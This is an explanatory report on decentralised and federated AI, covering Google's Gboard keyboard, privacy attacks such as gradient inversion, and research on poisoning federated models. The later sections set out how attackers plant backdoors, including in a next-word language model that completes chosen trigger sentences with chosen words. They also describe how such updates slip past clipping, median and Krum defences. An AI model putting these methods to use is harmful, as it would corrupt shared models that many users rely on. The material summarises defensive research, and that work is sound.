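# Decentralised and Federated AI: Spreading Training Data and Oversight Across Many Parties

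## What can be spread across many parties, and why that might make AI safer

In decentralised and federated AI, many parties rather than one organisation supply the training data, own the computers or check the results. Hospitals can train a shared diagnostic model while each keeps its own patients' records. Strangers on different continents can pool their computers to train one language model. Members of the public write much of the text that models learn from, vote on which model answers better, and search for faults. Advocates expect these arrangements to make AI more robust and less dependent on any single company, while critics expect poor coordination, sabotage, and no one accountable for the result.

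### What one organisation normally controls

A current AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Training begins with parameters that are close to random. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce the loss and moves on to the next example. The model's knowledge comes from an enormous number of these adjustments, not from anyone writing it in by hand, so whoever picks the examples shapes the model's behaviour.

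One processor is far too slow for a large model. The usual remedy, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe it, is to train several copies of the model at once. Each copy works through its own share of the data, changes its own parameters, and then synchronises with the others. The change that one copy computes is an update, and the rule for combining updates is called aggregation. The simplest rule is an average. If n copies start from the same parameters θ and compute the changes Δ₁, Δ₂, … Δₙ, then

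new θ = old θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Nothing in this formula requires the copies to sit in one building or belong to one owner.

In ordinary practice, one company usually controls the data, the computers, the testing and the release. Controlling the release means deciding when a model is ready and whether to publish its parameters for anyone to download or keep them on private servers. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how few people this can involve. Microsoft put $1 billion in a single year into developing the language model GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. The paper estimates that the Soviet state planning agency directed about as much investment per employee in 1975.

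### Spreading the parts separately

A project can spread out any one of these things without spreading the rest. Hospitals can keep their data while a single company runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. A company can spread its computers over five sites without sharing authority with anyone. Outsiders can test a model they didn't help train. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab by Singh, Lu and colleagues, adds coordination to data and computation as something that can be spread. A project can have thousands of contributors but only one coordinator, which chooses the participants, combines their contributions and releases the result.

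Four kinds of work go by similar names, and people often confuse them.

- **Federated learning** trains one shared model on data that stays with its holders, who send back updates instead of the data. In Google's phone keyboard, the phones compute updates from what their owners type, and Google combines them.
- **Distributed training** uses several sites under a single owner's control. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. The motive is largely electrical: by mid-2025 the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and that much power is hard to get in one place.
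- **Decentralised training** uses computers that belong to many independent parties, linked over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in this way. Its scattered machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, because newer training methods can cut the traffic between copies by as much as a factor of 500.
- **Crowd-based development** takes data, votes, rules or tests from large numbers of volunteers, users or paid workers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two models and vote, and the votes produce a public ranking.

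Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for training without any central coordinator, which no protocol had fully achieved when they wrote. A looser definition, also used in the literature, depends only on who owns the computers. It leaves open who controls them, which is usually the more interesting question.

### What the advocates promise

**More varied data should give more reliable models.** Siddarth and colleagues argue this from the history of central planning. In their account, planners fail because they cannot take in what local people know. They then push a few narrow measures too far and fix the values of a small, uniform group at everyone else's expense. The paper's alternatives are Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, which both draw on large numbers of people. Singh and colleagues argue more practically that much of the best data sits in hospitals, laboratories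 and personal devices whose owners will not hand it over, so training models where the data is held will draw on a wider range of it. A fair test would train one model at a single hospital and another across many, then compare them on patients from a hospital that neither was trained on.

The planning analogy has held up only in part. Siddarth and colleagues called the centralised pursuit of general intelligence unproductive as well as dangerous. Five years later, training at the largest scale remains concentrated and AI is proving the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that this approach is unproductive looks wrong. The objection that a small group's values spread with its systems still stands, because it does not depend on how capable those systems are.

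**Dividing control is meant to keep any single failure or takeover from bringing down the whole system.** Singh and colleagues argue that dividing control among many entities lowers the risk of a catastrophe that starts from one compromised component. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is the main proponent of the political version of this claim. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not hand more power to central authorities. His main reason is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites the Covid pandemic, when much of the world followed the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

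Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, has since applied the argument to AI companies, criticising a strategy called "plan C" that the writer Scott Alexander defends. In this plan, the companies most concerned with safety race ahead of their rivals, stop just short of dangerous capability, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. This is a serious argument for concentration, because a company with a lead has time for safety work that closely matched rivals lack. Buterin replies that a good strategy should work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas plan C works equally well for anyone who is sure of being the good side. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that one of his alternatives is to physically divide a model's parameters among several jurisdictions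 so that no organisation holds the full set. He has only medium confidence in any of this.

His view appears to have some popular support. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, quotes Buterin on nine informal polls he ran on Twitter. In every poll, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly over it by any single group. But the polls reflect the views of Buterin's followers, and a dislike of monopoly is not evidence that many competing AIs would keep one another in check.

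How much protection a project gets from having many parties depends on the rule that combines their decisions. Buterin's design for an emergency brake, for example, would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only while three international bodies all sign a new approval every week. An attacker who captures one body cannot keep the machines running against the will of the other two, but one deadlocked or hacked body can stop every machine in the world. Requiring only two of the three signatures would let the machines keep running if one signer were lost, but it would also let any two bodies overrule the third. Each rule protects against a different failure, so somebody has to decide in advance which failure matters more.

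**Independent checkers should catch more errors.** Singh and colleagues argue that safety and auditability require several entities throughout a system's life. In their medical example, outside validators keep their test cases private so that a developer cannot tune a model to the test, and the validators need not see all of the developer's parameters. The benefit depends on how independent the checkers are. Checkers who trained in the same way, or models that learned from the same text, tend to make mistakes on the same items, which can leave a large panel little better than one of its members.

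**Data holders should keep control of their data.** Federated learning partly achieves this by design, because the raw records stay where they are. Updates can still reveal records, though, and Singh and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model. There are two main defences. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the coordinator only the sum of the updates, never a single one. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a project releases, usually by adding noise. Control also ought to include being able to leave. A hospital that withdraws its consent can stop sending updates, but its earlier updates are already mixed into the parameters. The MIT paper lists removing past contributions among the capabilities that decentralised systems still have to develop.

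### What the critics expect instead

Coordination causes problems even when every participant is honest, as the MIT paper acknowledges while arguing for decentralisation. When participants hold different kinds of data, their updates pull the model in different directions, so federated training converges slowly and often produces a worse model. Slow devices delay the rest or drop out, and when they drop out, the model over-represents people with good internet connections. The variety that advocates consider the main benefit is therefore also a main technical obstacle, and existing remedies mostly rely on a central server to correct individual contributions.

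Decentralised training has a similar drawback. Kryś and colleagues found that the models trained over the internet by mid-2025 scored below conventional models of similar size, though their builders had mostly wanted to show that such training was possible. Large companies can also adopt any method that makes decentralised training work better. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey based on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems. It found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, but that there were working alternatives everywhere else. The center is sympathetic to the alternatives, so its concession about frontier training is more persuasive than its favourable findings about the alternatives. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* also argues that the alternatives do not need to match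 the frontier, which is plainly true for a hospital network or a keyboard.

One objection to spreading training across many parties is that someone could sabotage the model by poisoning it, which means corrupting it with harmful training data or updates. A crude attacker just tries to make the model fail, but a careful one plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker. Ordinary tests would miss the fault because their images contain no such stickers.

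Designers planning for the worst assume a Byzantine participant, one who may send anything, through error or malice. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Simple averaging does not protect against such a participant. Suppose nine honest participants would each raise a parameter by 0.1, and a tenth submits a change of −10. The average is −0.91, so one participant has reversed the decision of the other nine. Taking the median instead gives 0.1, the change the honest participants submitted.

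The median works only while honest participants are in the majority, which is hard to guarantee in a permissionless system, where anyone who follows the protocol can join without prior approval. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain influence. If the attacker in the example registers under ten names instead of one, the median of the nineteen submissions is −10. Singh and colleagues praise permissionless systems for letting in people of every background, but warn that anonymity lets malicious participants poison a system without consequences. Privacy makes this worse, because a coordinator who sees only the sum of the updates cannot pick out the one that looks wrong.

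Responsibility may become harder to assign as the number of contributors grows. The MIT paper concedes that without a central authority it is less clear where fault lies when something goes wrong, and Kryś and colleagues foresee models with no obvious point at which a government could step in.

The remaining objection is the opposite one, that systems described as decentralised still have a centre. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Under algorithmic centralisation, all updates pass through a single server. Under operational centralisation, the updates may travel freely, but one organisation assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages the resources. Systems can also become centralised again over time. Cryptocurrencies were meant to remove the middleman, but a few large exchanges now hold immense control over the trade in them. Even the MIT group, which aims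 for a system without a coordinator, would have a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules against bad actors. They may be right that such a system needs policing, but the super-nodes would then hold a power that ordinary participants lack.

The last two objections, that a project has a hidden centre and that nobody can be held responsible for it, usually don't both apply to the same project. If there is a hidden centre, there is somebody to hold responsible. Critics can still fairly raise both objections against the field as a whole.

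Buterin also writes that decentralised AI with no attention to defence has no good answer to catastrophe where attack is easier than defence, or to the prospect of AIs disempowering humans as a whole. He accepts that it may prevent a dictatorship by one faction.

Projects described as "decentralised" have spread very different things, so general argument can settle little of this. It is more useful to ask the same questions of each project. What did it spread (data, computers, testing or the decision to release), and among how many truly separate parties? Who kept the power to admit participants, write the aggregation rule, reject a contribution and publish the model? What improved, compared with what one competent organisation could have done with the same resources? What failed, who noticed, and did that person have the authority to fix it?

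## Google's phone keyboard: federated learning under one company

Gboard, the keyboard that comes installed on many Android phones, was one of the first products to use federated learning at scale, and it has had more than five billion downloads. It uses language models to help suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing errors. What users type is much better training data for these models than public web text, because people don't write messages the way they write web pages. It also needs no labelling, since the model learns to predict each word from the words before it. But typing also includes passwords and private conversations, so Google turned to federated learning.

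### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method under the name federated averaging. It runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. Google's server selects some phones. A phone is eligible only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered connection.
2. Each selected phone downloads the current model and trains it on the text stored on that phone, taking many small steps.
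3. Each phone uploads its new parameters, or just the change from the old ones. The text stays where it is.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more training examples. The average is the starting model for the next round.

If K phones take part, and phone k has nₖ examples and finishes with parameters θₖ, then

new θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

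Suppose a parameter stands at 0.50 and three phones take part. Phone A has 100 examples and finishes at 0.60, phone B has 300 and finishes at 0.52, and phone C has 600 and finishes at 0.45. The new value is (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52 + 600 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 0.486. Two of the three phones raised the parameter, yet it fell, because phone C's owner types the most. An unweighted average would have given 0.523.

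Phones have slow upload links, so sending parameters takes longer than computing them. Each phone therefore takes many training steps before it uploads anything. McMahan and colleagues tested this approach, called federated averaging, on ten million social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, treating each author as a phone and drawing 200 per round. The model needed 35 rounds to predict the next word correctly 10.5% of the time, compared with 820 when every phone took a single step per round.

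The method works only if all the phones start from the same model. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models, the result performed badly if the two had started from different random parameters, but better than either model if they had started from the same ones.

Uneven data can slow federated training considerably, as critics expect. In one test on handwritten digits, a network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when each simulated phone held a random mix of digits, but took 229 rounds when most phones held only two different digits. When data is spread evenly, the final accuracy can come close to that of ordinary training on pooled data. On a standard set of small photographs that researchers had divided evenly, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy, compared with 86% for pooled training.

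### What an update reveals

An update records how the model changed to fit one phone's text, so it carries information about that text. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, with some very simple models, an update shows exactly which words the user typed.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that more complex models leak too. Its method, now known as gradient inversion, starts with random noise in place of the private data. It computes the update that the noise would produce, compares this with the real update, and adjusts the noise to shrink the difference. By the time the two updates matched, the noise closely resembled the original data. The researchers recovered photographs of faces almost exactly, and sentences with only a few errors. But they had made the attack easier by using untrained networks and by altering the image networks to make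 the calculation smoother. Adding noise to the updates stopped the attack only at levels that cut an image model's accuracy from 76.3% to about 45%.

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about Gboard, using the next-word model extracted from the app. The model scores each of 9,502 dictionary words, and training moves the scores of typed words in one direction and all other scores in the opposite direction. Comparing the model before and after one phone's training therefore reveals most of the words typed. The retrained model also tends to reproduce the sentences it has just learned, which helps to put the words in order. The attack worked on batches of 16 to 256 four-word messages, and moderate noise did little to stop it.

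Suliman and Leith generated these updates from a public collection of text messages, not by intercepting anyone's typing. The attack also needs access to a single phone's update, and it cannot recover words outside the dictionary, so it would miss many names. The attack is still strong evidence that keeping text on the phone is not enough to keep it private.

Later work on images is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image classifiers and object detectors. They judged that an attacker would be unlikely to reconstruct private images in realistic configurations, even when the update came from a single image. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in that result, but they built a stronger attack than earlier ones before concluding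 that it usually failed. They assumed that the server follows the protocol and that the attacker has no model of what the private images look like.

Their finding may not carry over to text, because a keyboard model predicts the words the user typed, while an image classifier predicts only a label. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have extended gradient inversion to large batches, to leaks that build up over several rounds and to language models. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), the conditions under which such attacks are a realistic threat are still poorly understood.

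### Hiding each phone's update

Secure aggregation blocks access to individual phones' updates, which these attacks depend on. In the basic scheme, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

In the earlier example, the three phones changed the parameter by +0.10, +0.02 and −0.05. Leaving the weights aside, suppose A and B share the secret 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5. Then the server receives

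- from A: 0.10 + 7 + 3 = 10.10
- from B: 0.02 − 7 + 5 = −1.98
- from C: −0.05 − 3 − 5 = −8.05

The three messages add up to 0.07, the same as the real changes, but none of them resembles the update behind it. The full protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked update looks completely random. It also handles phones that drop out.

The protection assumes an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol although its operator may study everything it receives. A dishonest operator could carry out a Sybil attack by filling a round with fake phones, whose updates it already knows, and subtracting those updates from the sum to expose the one real phone's update. Suliman and Leith add that Google also runs the system that verifies the phones' identities, and they conclude that secure aggregation gives users no security against Google itself. They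 are right if Google is determined to cheat, but the technique still protects users from an intruder who can read the server's data without being able to change its software.

It is also slow, and it hides poisoned updates along with legitimate ones. In February 2024 Google was using it for only two of its next-word models, Spanish in Spain and US English. For the others, Google relied on internal rules described in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). Under these rules, the service combines updates immediately, does not log individual ones, and restricts staff access through code review and a requirement that several people approve sensitive actions.

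### Limiting what the finished model remembers

Secure aggregation does nothing about the finished model, which might memorise a phrase that only one person types and suggest it to a stranger. Differential privacy addresses this. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that one includes everything a certain person typed and the other includes none of it. Call the two datasets D and D′, and the training procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible models,

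P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome can become because of one person's data. At ε = 0, their data makes no difference. The number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions, and Google sets it to one in ten billion.

ε can be read as a limit on what an observer can learn from the model about whether a person's typing was in the training data. For an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that it was or wasn't, the limit, ignoring δ, is as follows.

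| Gboard model | ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.994 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 3.42 | 31 times | 97% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | about 7,300 times | 99.99% |
| Weakest guarantee reported in 2024 | 13.69 | about 880,000 times | over 99.999% |

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) follows a machine learning convention that treats ε = 1 as a strong guarantee and ε = 10 as a reasonable one. On the mathematics alone, "reasonable" is generous, since a factor of 22,000 rules out very little. The better defence of these models is that ε describes the worst case, and Xu and Zhang cite tests suggesting that real leakage may be smaller.

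*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google achieves the guarantee. Each phone shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, which limits each person's influence. The server then adds random noise, scaled to seven times that maximum size, to the sum of the updates and divides by the number of phones. This version gives each phone equal weight, so people who type more no longer count for more. After a phone takes part, a timer keeps it from taking part again, usually for two to six days.

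Noise large enough to hide one person's update barely affects an average over thousands. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500, raising the noise roughly in proportion. The larger rounds produced models of similar or slightly better quality with much stronger privacy. Having more participants therefore helps here, though mainly for speakers of widely used languages. For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and included each phone at most twice in 2,000 rounds. It could not be so selective in Portugal, where it estimated that about 830,000 phones were available, compared with 16.6 million in Brazil.

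### What the keyboard gained

Google launched its first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in 2022, for Spanish in Spain. By February 2024 it had more than 30 such models, in at least seven languages and 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy.

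Live tests suggest that privacy did little harm to quality. In US English, Xu and colleagues found that users picked a private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the non-private neural network it replaced, while its accuracy was 0.11% higher. In German, accuracy rose by 12.5%, but the new model there replaced a much older kind based on counts of short word sequences, so most of the gain probably came from the change of technology. Because these tests compared each model with its predecessor, they did not measure what Google would have gained by pooling everyone's typing in a data centre.

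Google has since used large language models to produce training text by turning web articles into chats or inventing messages between family members. It trained keyboard models on this synthetic text before training them further on phones. Before the phone training, their next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained on ordinary web text. Afterwards, the advantage was slight. Xu and Zhang write that federated training was "still critical" for launching these models, which is good evidence that real typing contains something the synthetic text lacks. They also use small models trained on phones to select the most realistic synthetic messages, which then help train the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature.

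Phones cannot train that larger model themselves. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at 10 to 20 million parameters, because of the phones' networks and hardware. The next-word and ranking models that Xu and colleagues describe have between 2.4 and 6.4 million.

### Moving the data to secure hardware

Under ordinary federated learning, users have to trust Google's server to add the right amount of noise. Each phone could instead add noise before it sends anything, but it would have to add enough to hide its own contribution, and the combined noise from all the phones would obscure rare signals.

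Google faced this problem when it looked for new words, such as "Wordle", to add to Gboard's dictionaries. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a system in which phones voted on spellings one character at a time and added noise to their votes. Each character position needed 500,000 users. The system found words that made up about 17% of the unknown words typed in English and Indonesian, but it could not work well for languages with few speakers.

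Google's replacement uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read their contents. The processor can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running inside, which is called attestation. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gboard uses this hardware to count new words.

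1. The phone receives a policy that lists the programs allowed to process its data. It checks that this policy appears in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. It also checks the attestation of a program called the ledger, which runs in secure hardware and holds the decryption keys. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts its words and uploads them.
3. The ledger gives the keys only to the programs on the list, and only as often as the policy allows. Without this limit, somebody could repeat the count many times and average the noise away.
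4. The programs add up the words, add noise and drop the rare ones. Google receives only the final list.

The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the older one needed weeks. It guarantees ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week, so one phone can change the odds of any result by at most a factor of three. The older system guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day if Google looked at individual votes.

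The drawback is that the words now leave the phone, although in encrypted form. Google's researchers have changed their idea of federated learning accordingly. A widely used definition from 2019 required raw data to stay with its holder. Daly and colleagues propose one under which holders instead control which programs may use their data and how anonymous the results must be. They would also move the training of large models from phones to secure servers. Both the data and the computation would then leave the user's phone, and the user's only remaining control would be the power to refuse.

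Outsiders can now read the source code that handles the uploaded words, confirm that it matches the programs Google runs, and look up the policies in the public log. They still have to trust the chip makers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) excludes three threats from its guarantees: physical attacks on the hardware, flaws in the processor, and side channels (indirect clues such as the timing of operations). Most phones also lack the hardware to attest to the software they run. Attestation proves only that a policy was followed, so an outsider who finds a published policy too permissive can object to it but cannot change it.

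Gascón and Raykova (2026) note in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new side-channel vulnerabilities. Their design, published in May 2026, therefore combines secure hardware with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total. Individual data stays encrypted even inside the secure hardware, so breaking the chip is no longer enough to expose it. Google will first use the design to measure how well Android SafetyCore, a service that helps protect users from unwanted content, detects such content.

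All of these deployments count or summarise data rather than train Gboard's language models. Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to extend the approach to model training soon, but four months later Xu and Zhang still described a training system with a "trusted server". Under that system, outsiders can inspect the published algorithm but have to take Google's word that the server adds the noise.

### What Google kept

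Google spread the data and the local training across millions of phones but kept control of almost every decision. Its engineers choose what to train, how to measure success and how much noise to add, and they can examine the model after each round of training. Google's reviewers check whether new uses protect privacy, and the company decides which models to release. Phone owners can turn off the training in Gboard's settings, but they have no vote on these decisions.

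The participation rules are among the most important of these decisions. Requiring phones to be charging and on an unmetered connection spares people's batteries and data plans, but favours people who can easily meet both conditions. McMahan and colleagues noted that American and British English speakers would probably plug in their phones at different times, so the timing of a training round can affect whose English the model learns.

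Central control helps against sabotage. Each phone must present a token showing that it is a genuine device, which makes it harder for an outsider to pose as thousands of phones, although Google itself could still let fake phones in. Central control also makes it clear that Google is responsible if Gboard suggests something harmful or leaks a private phrase, because Google chose the training method, ran the server and released the model. But the arrangement does little to reduce dependence on a single company, since no one else can run a training round if Google's server fails.

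Differential privacy also limits how much a person's past updates can affect the model after that person turns training off. The limit is strong when ε is near 1 but very weak at ε = 13.69.

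## Experiments in poisoning a federated model

Google can reject phones that fail its device check, but it cannot see how an accepted phone trains the model. A hacked phone can send back any numbers it likes, and a hospital that has accidentally mislabelled its scans can send back wrong ones. Since 2017, researchers have tested how much harm one such participant can do and which aggregation rules limit it.

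### Why a plain average is fragile

If nine participants submit a change of 1 and a tenth submits −100, the mean is −9.1, while the median is 1. If the tenth participant knows what the others sent, it can set the mean to any value it wants. To make the mean 5, it submits 41, because (9 × 1 + 41) / 10 = 5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this works against any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. The attacker can repeat the calculation for every parameter, and so choose the whole model.

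### Planting a backdoor

An attacker who ruins the model will soon be noticed. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used the same weakness to plant a backdoor that leaves the model's ordinary performance intact, a method they call model replacement.

1. The attacker downloads the current shared model, G, and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The result, X, behaves normally except when the trigger is present.
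2. Averaging would dilute the difference between X and G, so the attacker multiplies it by a factor γ (gamma) and submits G + γ(X − G).
3. The coordinator averages the submissions. Late in training, the honest changes are small and mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X.

In a plain average of ten participants, γ is 10. If a parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.70, the attacker submits a change of +2.00, ten times the 0.20 it wants, and the average moves by about 0.20. In the experiments γ was 100, because the coordinator applied only about a hundredth of each participant's change.

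One experiment used an image classifier with 100 participants, ten in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. These features occur naturally, so nobody has to alter a photograph later to trigger the wrong label. The other experiment was closer to word prediction on a phone keyboard, using a next-word model trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete chosen sentences with chosen words, such as suggesting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

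A single attacker taking part in a single round could plant a backdoor in the model. The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. When the researchers planted ten word backdoors at once, each worked at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

In the image experiment, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well over many rounds as one who controlled 20% but only supplied bad training data. In the word experiment, compromising 8 of 80,000 participants was enough for an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who only supplied bad data would have needed to compromise at least 400.

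Training by honest participants gradually overwrites a backdoor, and how long this takes depends on the trigger. A backdoor with a common opening and a rare ending ("like driving" followed by "Jeep") was among the weakest, yet it still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors with unusual opening sentences lasted longer, because training on honest participants' text rarely changes the parameters involved. Backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, while those planted when the model had nearly converged tended to last.

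*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than a slower attack in which several malicious participants submit backdoored updates over many rounds. Model replacement has the obvious weakness that the attacker's update is very large.

### The main defences

**Norm clipping**, which Gboard uses for privacy, shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit M. If ‖Δ‖ is the size, or norm, of an update (the square root of the sum of the squares of its parameter changes), then

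clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

With a limit of 0.1, the attacker's change of +2.00 in the earlier example would be cut to 0.1 and move the average by only 0.01. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also tested adding random noise after clipping, too little to protect privacy but enough to weaken a backdoor. Together, the two steps largely stopped model replacement.

How well clipping protects a federated model from backdoors depends on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% in an image classifier, and a tighter clipping limit with added noise cut it to 16%. In a language model trained on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping.

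**The median and the trimmed mean** treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values, where f is the number of attackers the coordinator wants to withstand, and averages the rest. In the opening example with f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −100 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight values average 1. Both methods need an honest majority.

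**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates. With n participants, of whom up to f may be malicious, the coordinator takes each update, finds the n − f − 2 others closest to it, and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

With five participants and one possible attacker, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The scores for a single parameter might be as follows.

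| Submitted change | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| −100 | 0.8 and 1.0 | about 20,400 |

Krum selects 1.0. It ignores distant updates because otherwise one attacker could submit an extreme value to pull the group's centre towards it, and an accomplice could submit a value at the new centre and be selected.

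Krum needs n, the number of participants, to be at least 2f + 3, where f is the number of attackers. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours may be malicious, which leaves as few as n − 2f − 2 honest ones, and the proof needs at least one. Krum therefore needs five participants to withstand one attacker and seven to withstand two. The proof also assumes that all honest updates are random draws from the same distribution, and that their spread is small compared with the size of the typical update.

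Coordinators often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. Multi-Krum had no proof of its own until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

These rules can reduce a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared them on an image task with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

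| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly because it uses only one participant's update per round. The median can also reduce accuracy more than it did here. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word experiment, it lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

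### Why unusual participants look like attackers

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discount updates that lie far from the others. That is reasonable if honest participants have similar data, but the main reason to train across many parties is that their data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents attacks that get past existing defences under those conditions. Its remedy is to sort participants into random groups, average each group's updates, and apply the robust rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the individual updates do. This requires more than twice as many groups as attackers, so it cannot help a federation of four hospitals.

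Measuring errors instead of distances doesn't remove the difficulty. *FedPCA* (2025) found that the shared model makes large errors both for participants with rare data and for those with wrong labels. Robustness methods reduce the influence of both groups, while fairness methods increase it. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that attackers can exploit this by hiding within the ordinary differences between honest updates.

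Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built backdoors from rare inputs. In one test, the attackers trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The honest participants had no pictures of these planes, so their training did little to correct the error. The attackers also kept their updates within the clipping limit from the start.

These attacks succeeded on images, handwriting, film-related tweets and next-word prediction when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. The strongest version got past clipping, noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a method related to the median. Krum helped the attack because it can select an attacker's model alone if that model is very close to the current one, so no averaging dilutes the backdoor. A weaker version, in which attackers could change only their data, usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum.

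Krum also rejected updates from honest participants. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates. In another test, one honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the finished model recognised WOW planes poorly. Without Krum, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

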